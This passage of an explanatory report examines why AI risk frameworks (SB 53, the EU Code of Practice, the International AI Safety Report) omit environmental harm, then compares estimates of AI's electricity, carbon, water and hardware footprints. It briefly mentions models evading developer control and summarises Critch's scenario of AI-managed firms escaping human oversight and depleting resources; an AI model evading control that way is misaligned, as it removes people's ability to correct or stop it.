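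This threshold is far lower than OpenAI's own. The gas-powered data centre in the earlier example would cause $1 billion of climate damage in about 18 months. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic left the environment out of the documents they wrote to comply with SB 53, which suggests that severity is not the reason for the omission. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers both SB 53 and the EU rules, has four categories: cyberattacks, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Anthropic's equivalent covers cyberattacks, CBRN, sabotage by AI and loss of control.

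The rest of the definition explains why. Emissions build up over years, so they are not a "single incident". Much of the damage they do is to health and ecosystems, which are not property. And the incident must involve the model doing one of the things on a short list:

- giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
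- evading the control of its developer or user

The aquifer example comes slightly closer to meeting SB 53's definition, because a court might treat the failure of a town's wells during one hot summer as a single incident. But running on a water-cooled server is neither a crime nor an escape, so the model would not have done anything on the law's list. Environmental damage could fall under SB 53 only if it resulted from something on that list, for example if a model attacked the controls of a chemical plant and poisoned a river, and the attack also killed enough people or destroyed enough property.

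### Systemic risk in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risk. Many follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose Safety and Security chapter explains how to do this. METR's (2025) model framework, based on this chapter, describes systemic risks as those that could foreseeably cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society.

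The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk doesn't require harm to come from a single incident or reach a dollar threshold, and it covers harm to public health and society, which emissions and water shortages can both cause. It could therefore include environmental harm much more easily than SB 53 could. But the Act also requires a systemic risk to be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Data centre emissions aren't specific to those capabilities, since an older, weaker model can cause just as many if enough people use it.

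The word "specific" seems to require that a capability cause a harm, not just accompany it. This weakens an otherwise reasonable argument for including environmental costs, which is that large ones come with high-impact capabilities almost by definition. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and SB 53 uses a similar threshold of 10²⁶. Both laws thus select models by the amount of computing used to train them, which is also a major factor in how much electricity training uses.

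Under the final version of the Code, published in July 2025, every signatory must assess four named risks: cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The environment is not one of the four, but an appendix includes it among examples of other risks that developers should consider when looking for further systemic risks, along with privacy, non-discrimination and the welfare of animals and other non-humans. The first draft, of November 2024, had a longer list of named risks, which included automated AI research and large-scale discrimination but not the environment. The Code deals with energy use in its separate Transparency chapter, as a matter of documentation.

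OpenAI's treatment of persuasion shows that the Code's compulsory list makes a difference. The company dropped persuasion from its own framework because it did not meet the company's rules for inclusion. Yet harmful manipulation, a closely related risk, is one of the four categories in OpenAI's compliance framework, because the Code requires it. OpenAI still finds this risk hard to test for. It calls its approach exploratory and says that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. The Code's drafters could have made environmental harm compulsory too, although they would first have had to reconcile it with the Act's "high-impact capabilities".

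### How the International AI Safety Report dropped the subject

The clearest case of environmental costs being removed comes from outside industry. The first International AI Safety Report (January 2025) had a section on risks to the environment, listed under "systemic risks" with the labour market, the gap in AI research between countries, market concentration, privacy and copyright. Its experts judged that general-purpose AI made a moderate but fast-growing contribution to global environmental impacts through its energy use and emissions.

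Bengio and colleagues dropped that section from the second edition, in February 2026, when they narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" and left other risks to other assessments. They did not argue that the environmental risk had shrunk or that the earlier section had been wrong.

The second edition still covers systemic risks to the labour market and to human autonomy (people's ability to make their own informed choices). Both develop gradually and need no attacker. If AI replaces office workers, it will do so through many ordinary business decisions, much as emissions build up. But more capable models can replace more workers, whereas a more capable model may use more or less electricity than its predecessor. The report thus applies roughly the same test as the developers' frameworks, even though governments backed it and it has no models to release.

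This makes the omission more consistent than it first appears, but also more widespread. A minister who wants to know about the dangers of advanced AI is likely to read this report, the developers' frameworks, or summaries of the two, and all of them now leave out the environment for the same reason.

### Catastrophic-risk research that includes the environment

Some researchers who study extreme risks do include environmental harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), by Ze Shen Chin, covers six risks: CBRN, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, geopolitical risk and environmental risk. For each one, Chin traces a pathway from the initial hazard to the final harm. Chin notes that the environmental hazard, unlike a weapon or a cyberattack, isn't tied to what a model can do. Developers' frameworks leave the environment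 out for this reason, but the paper shows that a catastrophic-risk analysis can include it by starting from pathways to harm.

Risto Uuk and colleagues reached a similar result in their literature review, *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024). They started with 1,781 documents, analysed 86 papers and sorted the risks into 13 categories, including environmental harm. They say they follow the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, but they summarise such risks as large-scale threats to whole societies or economies. Their summary leaves out the Act's requirement that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, and that requirement is the main obstacle to including environmental harm.

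Other writers treat ecological destruction as a consequence of losing control of AI. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a future in which companies hand more and more of their management to AI systems. The companies trade mainly with each other and grow very fast, and people gradually lose the ability to understand or stop them. Machines don't need farmland, drinking water or oxygen, so the automated economy slowly uses these up until humans can't survive.

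Developers' frameworks only partly cover this outcome under loss of control. In Critch's story, no single model escapes or rebels, and each may do what its owner wants. The damage comes from competition between companies, which tests of one model at a time would probably miss. The story also has little to do with today's data centres, whose owners could still decide to build fewer of them or power them differently.

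## How much electricity, carbon and water does AI use, and why do estimates differ?

The world's data centres used roughly 450 to 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, and AI probably used between a fifth and two-fifths of that. Researchers broadly agree on the total and on the resulting carbon emissions. Estimates of water use differ about tenfold, as do many published figures for the energy used to produce one chatbot answer. Most of the disagreement arises because the estimates include different things.

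### Totals and forecasts

The IEA estimates that data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025 and expects them to use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University report, gives 448 TWh for 2025 and 945 TWh for 2030. The 2030 figure matches the forecast the IEA made in 2025, so the agreement between the two reports isn't independent confirmation. That forecast also had a wide range, in which data centres could reach about 4.4% of world demand by 2035, according to PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030*.

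Data centres still account for a small part of the growth in the world's electricity demand. According to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), they added about 70 TWh in 2025, while total use grew by more than 800 TWh. Their share of growth is expected to be much larger in the United States. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from the government-funded Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates that American data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. It projects that they will use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8%, which would account for a third of the growth in American demand over those six years.

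AI's part of these totals is harder to estimate because companies don't report it separately. Aczel and colleagues put it at 93 TWh in 2025. *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* (de Vries-Gao, 2025) starts from estimates that AI hardware drew 9.4 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and could draw 23 gigawatts by the end of 2025. Sustained for a full year, those levels would use 82 and 201 TWh.

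The IEA's figures imply an estimate somewhere in between. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a presentation for the agency, projects that electricity use will triple at AI-focused data centres by 2030 and grow by 40% at conventional ones. Those rates fit the IEA's totals only if AI-focused sites used about 170 TWh in 2025 and will use about 500 TWh in 2030. These figures only roughly approximate AI's own electricity use, since some AI runs in conventional data centres.

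| Estimate | Area | Recent use (TWh) | Use in 2030 (TWh) | AI's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | World | 485 (2025) | 950 | AI-focused sites: about 35%, rising to just over half |
| Aczel and colleagues | World | 448 (2025) | 945 | AI workloads: about 20%, rising to 40% |
| Smith and colleagues | United States | 192 (2024) | 649 (range 521–843) | AI servers, without their cooling: 55% in 2030 |

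The US and global forecasts are hard to reconcile. If the United States used 649 of the world's 950 TWh in 2030, electricity use by data centres elsewhere would grow by only about a fifth in five years. Smith and colleagues note that the IEA's 2025 forecast for the United States was much lower, at about 430 TWh, and attribute the difference to different assumptions about how many chips companies will install.

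Their own forecast may be too high because they assume that every custom AI chip, such as Google's TPU, goes to an American data centre, although Google also rents out TPUs in Taiwan and the Netherlands. They also don't model shortages of grid power, whereas the IEA expects bottlenecks in grid equipment and chip supply to slow the industry. The American forecast is therefore closer to what companies plan to install, while the IEA's is closer to what they will be able to get running.

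### From chips to terawatt-hours

Smith and colleagues build their total from the hardware up. They take the number of servers that manufacturers ship each year, assume how long each one stays in service, and multiply the number in operation by the average power of a server and the hours in a year. Then they add storage, networking and cooling. The average power is the hardest part, because a server spends much of its time drawing far less than its rated maximum:

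Average power = (working power × utilisation) + (idle power × (1 − utilisation))

Utilisation is the share of a server's computing capacity that is used over the year. Companies need enough servers to handle user requests in the busiest hour of the day, so Smith and colleagues assume that these servers will average 20% utilisation in 2030. They assume 80% for servers that train models.

Suppose a server can draw at most 10 kilowatts, but draws 8 when working and 2 when idle. At 20% utilisation it averages 3.2 kilowatts, and half of the electricity is used while the server is idle. If the same server draws 3 kilowatts when idle and runs at 30% utilisation, the average rises to 4.5 kilowatts.

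Nobody outside the industry has good measurements of idle power or inference utilisation. Some experts told the Berkeley researchers that idle power could be half of maximum power in commercial use, while a chip designer confirmed the original assumption of a fifth. Raising both idle power and inference utilisation by ten percentage points lifts the forecast for 2030 from 649 to 782 TWh. That increase of 133 TWh is larger than Aczel and colleagues' estimate of the electricity used by all the world's AI in 2025.

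The other assumptions matter less. If AI servers last four years instead of five, the forecast falls to 590 TWh, because fewer are in operation at any time. If companies install 15% fewer AI chips, it falls to 578 TWh. Chip forecasts can change by more than 15%. One market research firm cut its forecast of 2030 shipments by as much as half over successive releases. But it also raised its revenue forecast, because companies are buying fewer, more powerful chips, so electricity use may not fall in proportion.

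News stories often give the size of planned data centres in gigawatts. Multiplying the gigawatts of planned grid connections by the hours in a year gives roughly double the likely electricity use. The 649 TWh works out at an average of 74 gigawatts, but Smith and colleagues calculate that the sites would need grid connections for 148 gigawatts, because operators use only about half the capacity they request.

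### The formulas

Three formulas convert the electricity used for computing into a site's total electricity, emissions and water:

- Facility electricity = computing electricity × PUE
- Emissions = facility electricity × emissions per kilowatt-hour from the grid
- Water consumed = (computing electricity × WUE) + (facility electricity × water consumed per kilowatt-hour generated)

The earlier estimate for GPT-3 used the water formula. For emissions, if computing uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours at a PUE of 1.2, the whole facility uses 1,200 kilowatt-hours. On a grid that emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, that causes 480 kg of emissions.

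PUE varies least. Smith and colleagues put the 2024 average at 1.45 for American data centres, and at about 1.15 for those with AI equipment. Emissions per kilowatt-hour vary much more. Aczel and colleagues put them around 90% below the world average in France, Sweden and Switzerland, and 51% above it in India. In the example, using the Swedish or French grid would cut emissions from 480 kg to around 50 kg. In the company reports that de Vries-Gao compares, on-site water use ranges from 0.15 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing at Amazon to 1.61 at the Chinese company Baidu.

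According to *Quantifying and Disclosing the Environmental Footprint of AI in Research*, most AI research papers give none of these inputs, only processor hours, the number of calculations or the size of the model, so readers cannot compare the environmental effects of two projects.

### Carbon: the local grid or the clean-power contract

Estimates of data centres' total emissions agree fairly well. The IEA estimates 182 million tonnes of carbon dioxide for 2024, which de Vries-Gao calculates to be 396 grams per kilowatt-hour generated. Aczel and colleagues estimate 189 million tonnes for 2025 by multiplying data centres' total electricity use by the world average of about 422 grams per kilowatt-hour.

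De Vries-Gao estimates that AI alone emitted 33 to 80 million tonnes of CO2 in 2025. Nearly all of that range comes from uncertainty about how much electricity AI used. The CO2 emitted per kilowatt-hour is also uncertain, because nobody outside the companies knows which sites run the AI. The US grids that supply Apple, Google and Meta data centres emit from 170 to 460 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour.

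Forecasts differ more. Aczel and colleagues expect 399 million tonnes in 2030, whereas the IEA expects about 350 million tonnes in 2035. Their electricity forecasts for 2030 are almost identical, but Aczel and colleagues apply the same 422 grams to 2030 as to 2025, as if electricity would be no cleaner by then. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A UN report details the increasingly serious consequences of AI*, Alfonso Valencia of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center similarly warned that the projections depend on assumptions about efficiency, electricity sources and cooling, and are not "absolute truths".

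A Cornell-led study found that, by the end of the decade, the data centre boom in the United States alone could add as much carbon each year as 5 to 10 million cars (Marshall, 2025, *3-year study maps CO2 spikes from AI data center boom*).

A company's choice of accounting method can change its reported emissions more than any of these factors. Location-based emissions reflect the local grid's mix of power plants. Market-based emissions credit the company for clean power it buys under contract, even if the electricity reaching its servers comes partly from gas or coal. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) puts Google's 2024 emissions at 345 grams per kilowatt-hour by the location-based method and 94 by the market-based method. For the 32 TWh Google used that year, the totals are about 11 million and 3 million tonnes.

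The location-based figure is safer for adding up AI's effect on the climate, because outsiders can rarely tell which clean-power contracts led to new plants. There is also a reasonable case for the market-based figure, since it rewards companies for buying clean power, and some of their contracts pay for wind and solar farms that nobody would otherwise have built. But a contract with an existing plant may only take clean electricity away from other customers. Kaveh Madani, a co-author of the UN University report, argues in *Energy, water use and pollution of AI and data centers* (Borenstein, 2026) that those customers then fall back on dirtier power.

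### Why water estimates differ tenfold

The IEA estimated that data centres consumed 560 billion litres of water in 2023. De Vries-Gao attributes 373 billion of that to power plants, 140 billion to cooling on site and 47 billion to making the hardware. Aczel and colleagues put the figure for 2025 at 4.5 trillion litres, eight times as much, even though they count only the water used to generate electricity and, as Borenstein points out, did not examine cooling on site.

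Water estimates differ mainly because they assign different amounts of water to each kilowatt-hour of electricity. Data centres used more electricity in 2025 than in 2023, but that growth explains little of the gap. The IEA's figures work out at about one litre per kilowatt-hour. Li and colleagues used 3.1 litres for the United States, the figures in Meta's own report work out at 3.9, and Aczel and colleagues used ten.

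Their higher figure seems to come largely from hydropower and bioenergy. Reservoirs lose water to evaporation, and crops grown for fuel need a lot of water. Aczel and colleagues put bioenergy's water footprint at more than 30 times that of coal, and the footprint of Brazil's grid, which runs mostly on hydropower, at nearly three times the world average. It's debatable how much of this water to attribute to data centres, since a reservoir may also store water for farms and cities, and its water evaporates at the same rate whether or not a server is running.

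The world average is also a poor fit for data centres. Nearly half of them are in the United States, where, by Aczel and colleagues' own estimates, generating electricity consumes at least 43% less water per kilowatt-hour than the world average. Using each country's figure would probably have lowered their total considerably.

De Vries-Gao estimates AI's water use in 2025 at 313 to 765 billion litres, or about 3.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, counting both data-centre cooling and power plants. The top of that range is higher than the IEA's total for all data centres worldwide in 2023. Aczel and colleagues estimate over 900 billion litres for AI's 93 TWh of electricity, which is more than the top of de Vries-Gao's range, even though that figure covers twice as much electricity.

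A more precise total would still be a poor measure of the harm, because the damage from using a litre of water depends on where and when it is taken. Microsoft's data centre at Middenmeer in the Netherlands used about 84 million litres in 2021, a negligible share of any global estimate. But it used that water during a severe drought, and earlier estimates had been 12 to 20 million litres, so local farmers have opposed the data centre ever since. Totals that include both cooling and power generation also combine water from different places, since the power plant may draw on a river hundreds of kilometres from the data centre.

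Annual company averages also hide these differences. Google's data centres consume an average of 1.15 litres of water on site per kilowatt-hour, but Elsworth and colleagues say that new ones in places with high water stress will normally use air cooling. Such a site would consume almost no water for cooling, while an older one in a dry region could consume far more than the average on a hot afternoon.

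### What one Gemini prompt uses

Most people see AI's environmental costs expressed as a figure for a single prompt. For a long time, outsiders could only estimate that figure. In 2023, De Vries-Gao suggested that a ChatGPT prompt used about 3 watt-hours. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI suggested about 0.3 watt-hours, assuming newer chips and a more efficient model. In June 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the average ChatGPT prompt used 0.34 watt-hours, but he didn't explain what that included.

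Two months later, Elsworth and colleagues published the first detailed measurement from a large AI company. They measured the energy used by the machines behind Google's Gemini assistant and divided it by the number of prompts. They found that the median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours, about what a television uses in nine seconds.

| Where the energy goes | Watt-hours per prompt |
|---|---|
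| AI chips at work | 0.14 |
| Ordinary processors and memory in the same servers | 0.06 |
| Idle machines kept ready for busy periods or failures | 0.02 |
| Cooling, power conversion and other site overheads | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.24 |

They also calculated a narrow estimate, to match the way many researchers test models. It counts only the AI chips in the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres, and gives 0.10 watt-hours for the same prompts, less than half the broad figure.

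Idle machines account for only a tenth of Google's energy per prompt, whereas the inference server in the earlier example used half its energy while waiting. The gap is partly because Elsworth and colleagues count a machine as idle only when it has no work, so a machine working well below its capacity still counts as active. Google may also be better than most at keeping its chips busy, since it moves models between machines as demand changes.

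The date of an estimate matters as much as its boundary. Elsworth and colleagues report that energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in a year, which implies about 8 watt-hours in May 2024. That is well above de Vries-Gao's estimate for ChatGPT, which many people later cited as an exaggeration. Old and new estimates can therefore differ greatly without either being wrong. Part of the fall may reflect Google's use of smaller models for ordinary questions, so energy use may not have fallen 33-fold for every task.

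### The critics' reply

Google estimates that the same prompt emits 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and uses 0.26 millilitres of water, or about five drops. Some researchers whose work the paper cites, including de Vries-Gao and Shaolei Ren (co-author of *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*), objected that Google had left out the water used at power plants and had counted carbon only by the market-based method. TechRadar's *Google reveals just how much energy each Gemini query uses* made the same two criticisms.

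Ren also called the comparison with earlier research misleading. Google had compared its on-site water use with the highest total in Ren's study, which included water used by power plants, according to Digital Watch's *Google claims Gemini uses less water and energy per text prompt*. In *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, Masley instead criticized press coverage that accused Google of "hiding" information, and said the coverage lacked actual numbers.

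Google's paper contains enough data to work out some of those numbers. Location-based carbon accounting raises the prompt's emissions from 0.03 to about 0.09 grams. Including power-plant water at the American average raises its water use from 0.26 to about 1 millilitre, and using Aczel and colleagues' much higher water intensity raises it to about 2.7 millilitres. The critics were right that Google's choices made its figures several times lower. But both recalculated water figures are still far below the 10 to 50 millilitres per response in Ren's study, which looked at the much older GPT-3.

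The critics' complaint about the median is more serious for estimating AI's total footprint. A median is the middle value, so it is unaffected by how extreme the largest values are. If nine prompts in ten use 0.24 watt-hours and the tenth uses 5, the median is 0.24 but the mean is about 0.72. Multiplying the median by the number of prompts would then underestimate total electricity use by about two-thirds.

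Google also calculates its median in an unusual way. Elsworth and colleagues average the energy per prompt for each model, then rank the models and report the average for whichever model handles the middle prompt. They did this because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy, which makes the mean unstable. The method is a sensible way to describe a typical prompt, but it leaves out the prompts that matter most for total energy use. Ren also criticised Google for not saying how long the median prompt was. The figure covers only text prompts and excludes training, users' devices and the networks that connect them to Google.

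### Why benchmarks disagree

Independent researchers can't measure Gemini or ChatGPT directly, so they run models with public weights on their own hardware. The results vary widely even for the same model. Elsworth and colleagues compare two sets of measurements for Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, which work out to about 0.28 and 1.7 watt-hours per prompt.

Much of that gap comes from batching, which means processing many users' requests together. A chip must read a model's parameters from memory to produce each piece of text, and with batching, one reading serves all the requests. The AI Energy Score, a public ranking of models, tests one request at a time, which makes models easy to compare but probably overstates the energy they use in a busy data centre. ML.ENERGY, another benchmark, is designed to reproduce realistic loads. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), a study of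 Nvidia's Blackwell chips, found that efficiency improved by a factor of 3.2 as the load rose from 1 to 16 requests a second.

Estimates also differ because they include different parts of the energy used. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) covers six hardware platforms, from desktop graphics cards to a server with eight data-centre chips. All its experiments together used about 1.34 megawatt-hours, including discarded attempts. That figure covers mainly the accelerators and excludes cooling, power-supply losses, model loading, idle time between runs and, in most of the machines, the ordinary processors. Scaling it up by Google's ratio of total energy to chip energy would give about 2.3 megawatt-hours.

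A benchmark that tests one request at a time will therefore tend to overestimate, and one that counts only the chips will tend to underestimate. These errors can partly cancel in a benchmark that does both, so a plausible result doesn't prove that the method is good.

### Reasoning and agents

Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer. In the Blackwell study, extended thinking produced 21–75% more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per problem but changed the energy per token by less than 1%, so almost all the extra energy came from the extra text.

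Agents, which carry out a task in many steps, also use more energy because they repeatedly reread a growing record of their work, and because the chips may sit idle while an agent waits for a search or a program to finish. *Where Does the Energy Go?* reports that agent work done one step at a time used 63 times as much energy per output token as a fully loaded server. A company that runs thousands of agents together can use idle chips for other work, so its ratio should be lower.

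*TokWatt* (2026), a database that records what each energy figure includes, lists figures from 0.0023 watt-hours for classifying a piece of text to 2,150 watt-hours for a software developer's day with coding agents. One agent task uses about 150 watt-hours, roughly 600 times as much as Google's median prompt. The evidence for agents is thin because it consists of two people's records of their own use, combined with energy per token that they estimated rather than measured.

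The biggest unknown is the energy an agent needs to reread text that the system has already processed and stored. One of the two analysts, Couch, estimates 1,950 watt-hours per million tokens written, 390 per million new tokens read and 39 per million stored tokens reread. If an agent wrote 20,000 tokens, read 100,000 new ones and reread a million stored ones, each part of the task would use 39 watt-hours, for a total of 117. The other analyst, Hausfather, allows for rereading to use from 1% to 25% as much energy as reading new text, which would put the total for this task between 82 and 176 watt-hours.

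Even at the low end, an agent task uses much more energy than a chat. *TokWatt* calculates that if a billion people each asked for twenty short answers and ten agent tasks a day, average demand would be about 63 gigawatts, nearly as much as one forecast for all the world's data centres in 2026. Almost all of it would come from the agents. By contrast, the IEA estimates that replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would take less than 4 TWh a year. In Kauf's presentation, the projected growth in AI's energy use also depends on agents and other new uses, because simple text generation now needs so little energy.

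"A prompt" is also a poor unit because generating an image takes far less energy than generating a video. Aczel and colleagues give 2.9 watt-hours for a typical AI image and more than 415 for a long, high-resolution video clip. For common video models, energy use rises with the square of the number of frames, so a clip half as long needs about a quarter of the energy.

### Adding the training

Per-prompt figures usually exclude training, and the public numbers for training are a mix of disclosures and guesses. Aczel and colleagues give 21 gigawatt-hours (GWh, or millions of kilowatt-hours) for Meta's largest Llama 3 model, about 16 times the figure for GPT-3. For GPT-4, they cite independent estimates of 50 to 70 GWh. They had no data on GPT-5's training, so they extended the trend from its predecessors to get 100 GWh. The French company Mistral has reported 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide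 and 281 million litres of water for its Large 2 model, which PC Gamer attributes to training.

Training energy adds little to each prompt when it is spread over enough use. ChatGPT handles about 2.5 billion prompts a day, according to Aczel and colleagues. If GPT-4's training took 60 GWh and the model had served a year of prompts at that rate, training would add about 0.07 watt-hours to each.

That probably understates training's share, because developers also run many experiments and failed attempts before the final run. Smith and colleagues assume that training took about 35% of the power that AI servers drew in 2024, falling to 20% by 2030. A company that trains new models every few months also spreads each model's training energy over a shorter period of use.

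### From one prompt to the total

If each prompt uses 0.34 watt-hours, as Altman says, ChatGPT's 2.5 billion prompts a day use about 0.3 TWh a year. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in operation in September 2026, has about 946 megawatts of computing equipment. Running continuously at full power, that equipment would use about 8.3 TWh a year, excluding cooling, or 27 times as much as the prompts.

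No site runs at full power all year, but even at 30% of full power, Colossus 2 would use eight times as much electricity as Altman's per-prompt figure implies for ChatGPT. This doesn't show that Altman's figure is wrong, because OpenAI does not own Colossus 2.

ChatGPT prompts also account for little of the total in the UN University report. Aczel and colleagues assume a slightly higher 0.42 watt-hours per prompt, which gives 0.38 TWh a year for ChatGPT, or about 0.4% of the 93 TWh they attribute to all AI. Unless one of the two estimates is badly wrong, the rest must come from training, agents, images, video, business customers and the AI inside search engines and social media. Counting chips and the power they draw gives a better estimate of AI's total footprint than multiplying the number of prompts by the energy each one uses.

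## What do mining, chipmaking and discarded hardware add?

Making AI hardware adds modestly to AI's carbon emissions, but it causes most of the toxic pollution and metal depletion from training a model. The evidence on hardware is weaker than the evidence on electricity use. Researchers have taken AI chips apart to find out what is in them, but most figures for the damage caused by making them describe the mining and chip industries as a whole.

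### Which metals, and from where

*From FLOPs to Footprints* (Falk, Corrêa and colleagues, 2025) reports the contents of an NVIDIA A100, a graphics card that many companies used to train models in the early 2020s. Laboratory staff ground up its parts, dissolved them in acid and identified 32 elements. The card is about 90% heavy metals, mostly copper. Much of the copper is in the heat sink, a metal block that draws heat away from the chip. The card contains only traces of precious metals.

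The paper also estimates how many cards a model's training wears out. It divides the number of calculations the training needs by the number one card can do in its working life. For GPT-4, the estimate is 1,174 to 8,800 cards, depending on how long cards last and how much of their speed the training uses. At 1.5 kg each, they weigh roughly 2 to 13 tonnes. Mines produce more than 20 million tonnes of copper a year, so one model has almost no effect on copper mining.

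Schön and colleagues collect evidence of damage from mining and refining the metals in ordinary servers.

| Metal | Use in a data centre | Documented damage |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | Server cases, heat sinks | A store of caustic "red mud" burst at Ajka, Hungary, in 2010 |
| Tin | Solder | Poorer water quality and dying coral around Bangka Belitung, Indonesia |
| Tantalum | Capacitors | Deforestation, landslides and radioactive pollution of rivers in the Democratic Republic of Congo |
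| Rare earths | Magnets in disk drives and cooling equipment | Higher levels in the air downwind of mining waste at Baotou, China |
| Gold | Connectors | More than 1,000 tonnes of mercury a year from small-scale mining worldwide |

None of this evidence traces metal from a particular mine to an AI server, and AI's share of the damage is probably small. A standard server contains 1.2 grams of gold, so ten million servers would contain 12 tonnes, while mines produce more than 3,000 tonnes a year. AI servers contain more metal, but their manufacturers rarely publish a full list of materials.

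### Inside a chip factory

Chipmakers rinse wafers with ultra-pure water, which contains almost no salts or particles, because a single speck can ruin a circuit. A large factory can use 38 million litres a day. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, withdrew 105 billion litres of water in 2022 and discharged 71 billion as wastewater, which contained pollutants such as hydrofluoric acid.

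Schön and colleagues cite two estimates of the water used each year to make all chips, including those for phones and cars. Scaling up from TSMC's use gives less than 200 billion litres, and scaling up from European factories' use gives 450 billion. De Vries-Gao estimated that running AI used 313 to 765 billion litres in 2025, so making AI chips almost certainly uses much less water than running them. Chipmaking's water use can still matter locally. When Taiwan rationed water in 2021, the government gave chipmakers priority over farmers, according to LSE.

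To carve the circuits, chipmakers put the wafer in a chamber of fluorinated gas and use electricity to break the gas into reactive fragments, which eat away the exposed material. Some gas passes through unused, and whatever the factory fails to capture or destroy enters the atmosphere. Nitrogen trifluoride, which chipmakers use to clean the chambers, warms the climate about 17,000 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide over a century. Fluorinated gases account for up to 80–90% of a factory's direct emissions, and switching to clean electricity would not reduce the emissions from these gases.

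Some of the PFAS in a chip factory's wastewater comes from the light-sensitive coatings used to transfer circuit patterns to the wafer. No published assessment of AI chips reports PFAS pollution separately, so AI's contribution is unknown.

### The carbon in one chip

Several groups have estimated the emissions from making an AI chip. In *More than Carbon* (2025), Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues combined the laboratory analysis of the A100 with standard databases on the impacts of industrial processes. ADEME, the French environment agency, covered eight graphics cards in *Life Cycle Assessments of GPUs for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). NVIDIA has published footprints for boards that hold eight of its chips, and Google has assessed its own TPUs.

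| Chip | Assessed by | What the figure includes | Emissions per chip (kg CO₂ equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight graphics cards | ADEME | Card, excluding its use | 60–150 |
| A100 (2020) | Falk and colleagues | Card, excluding its use | 141 |
| H100 (2022) | NVIDIA, cited by Morand and colleagues | An eighth of the board, up to the factory gate | 164 |
| H100 (2022) | Morand and colleagues | Card, up to the factory gate | 225 |
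| B200 (2024) | NVIDIA | An eighth of the board, up to the factory gate | 284 |
| Five Google TPUs | Schneider and colleagues | Chip and its share of the server, including transport | 208–585 |

Google's figures are higher partly because they include the rest of the server. The two H100 estimates differ mainly in memory, which accounts for 176 kg in Morand and colleagues' model and 68 kg in NVIDIA's. When Falk and colleagues used a different database for the A100's main chip and memory, the result changed by about 50%.

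The emissions from producing each chip are rising, largely because newer chips have more memory. Producing NVIDIA's B200 board emits 73% more carbon than producing its H100 board, but the B200 computes a little more than twice as fast, so production emissions per calculation have fallen.

Emissions from making AI hardware are still small next to those from electricity. Morand and colleagues estimate that making the AI cards NVIDIA sold in the year to September 2024 emitted about 0.7 million tonnes, with a range of 0.4 to 1.1 million. Including the rest of the server might double that figure. De Vries-Gao estimates that AI's electricity use in 2025 emitted 33 to 80 million tonnes.

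The fullest company assessment of a whole model is Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025), which two outside consultancies reviewed. It covers the training of Mistral's Large 2 model and, apparently, 18 months of use. According to Schön and colleagues, hardware accounts for 11% of the carbon emissions and 5% of the water use. Mistral approximated the impact of making the graphics cards because it found no reliable inventory of what goes into them.

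### Where making outweighs running

Falk and colleagues estimated 16 kinds of environmental impact, including carbon emissions, from training GPT-4 in Iowa. For each, they compared the share that came from making the GPU cards with the share that came from running them. Running the cards accounted for the largest share of ten impacts, and making them accounted for the largest share of several others.

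| Impact of training GPT-4 | Larger source | Its share |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Running | 97% |
| Fossil fuel use | Running | 96% |
| Water use | Running | 86% |
| Cancer-causing pollution | Making | 95% |
| Nutrient pollution of fresh water | Making | 81% |
| Depletion of minerals and metals | Making | 71% |

The figures cover only the graphics cards, and including other equipment would change them. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026), which assessed a speech model called Moshi, found that power supplies were a leading cause of metal depletion.

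The cancer result depends heavily on the heat sink, which causes 91% of the toxicity from making a card. The researchers measured the heat sink's copper content but took the figure for pollution per kilogram of copper from a database. The 95% is therefore a share of an estimated total and does not measure how many people fall ill, or where.

Falk and colleagues also compare each impact with a personal "budget", the amount the planet can tolerate in a year divided by the world's population. Training GPT-4 used the yearly climate budgets of 11,522 people, the cancer-causing pollution budgets of 708 and the metal budgets of 678. On this measure, the harms from making hardware are much smaller than the climate harm, but people who live near a copper mine or a smelter bear far more than an average share of the hardware harms.

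The metal depletion figures are the least comparable between studies. Assessors weight each metal by its scarcity relative to antimony. With Mistral AI's weights, one gram of gold counts as much as nearly 15 tonnes of copper. Under those weights, a copper heat sink couldn't cause 80% of a card's metal depletion, as it does in Falk and colleagues' results, so the two studies must be using very different weights.

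### Three years or six

An assessor who wants the footprint of one training run has to decide how much of the hardware's embodied emissions to charge to it. The usual method spreads them over the hours that the hardware spends working:

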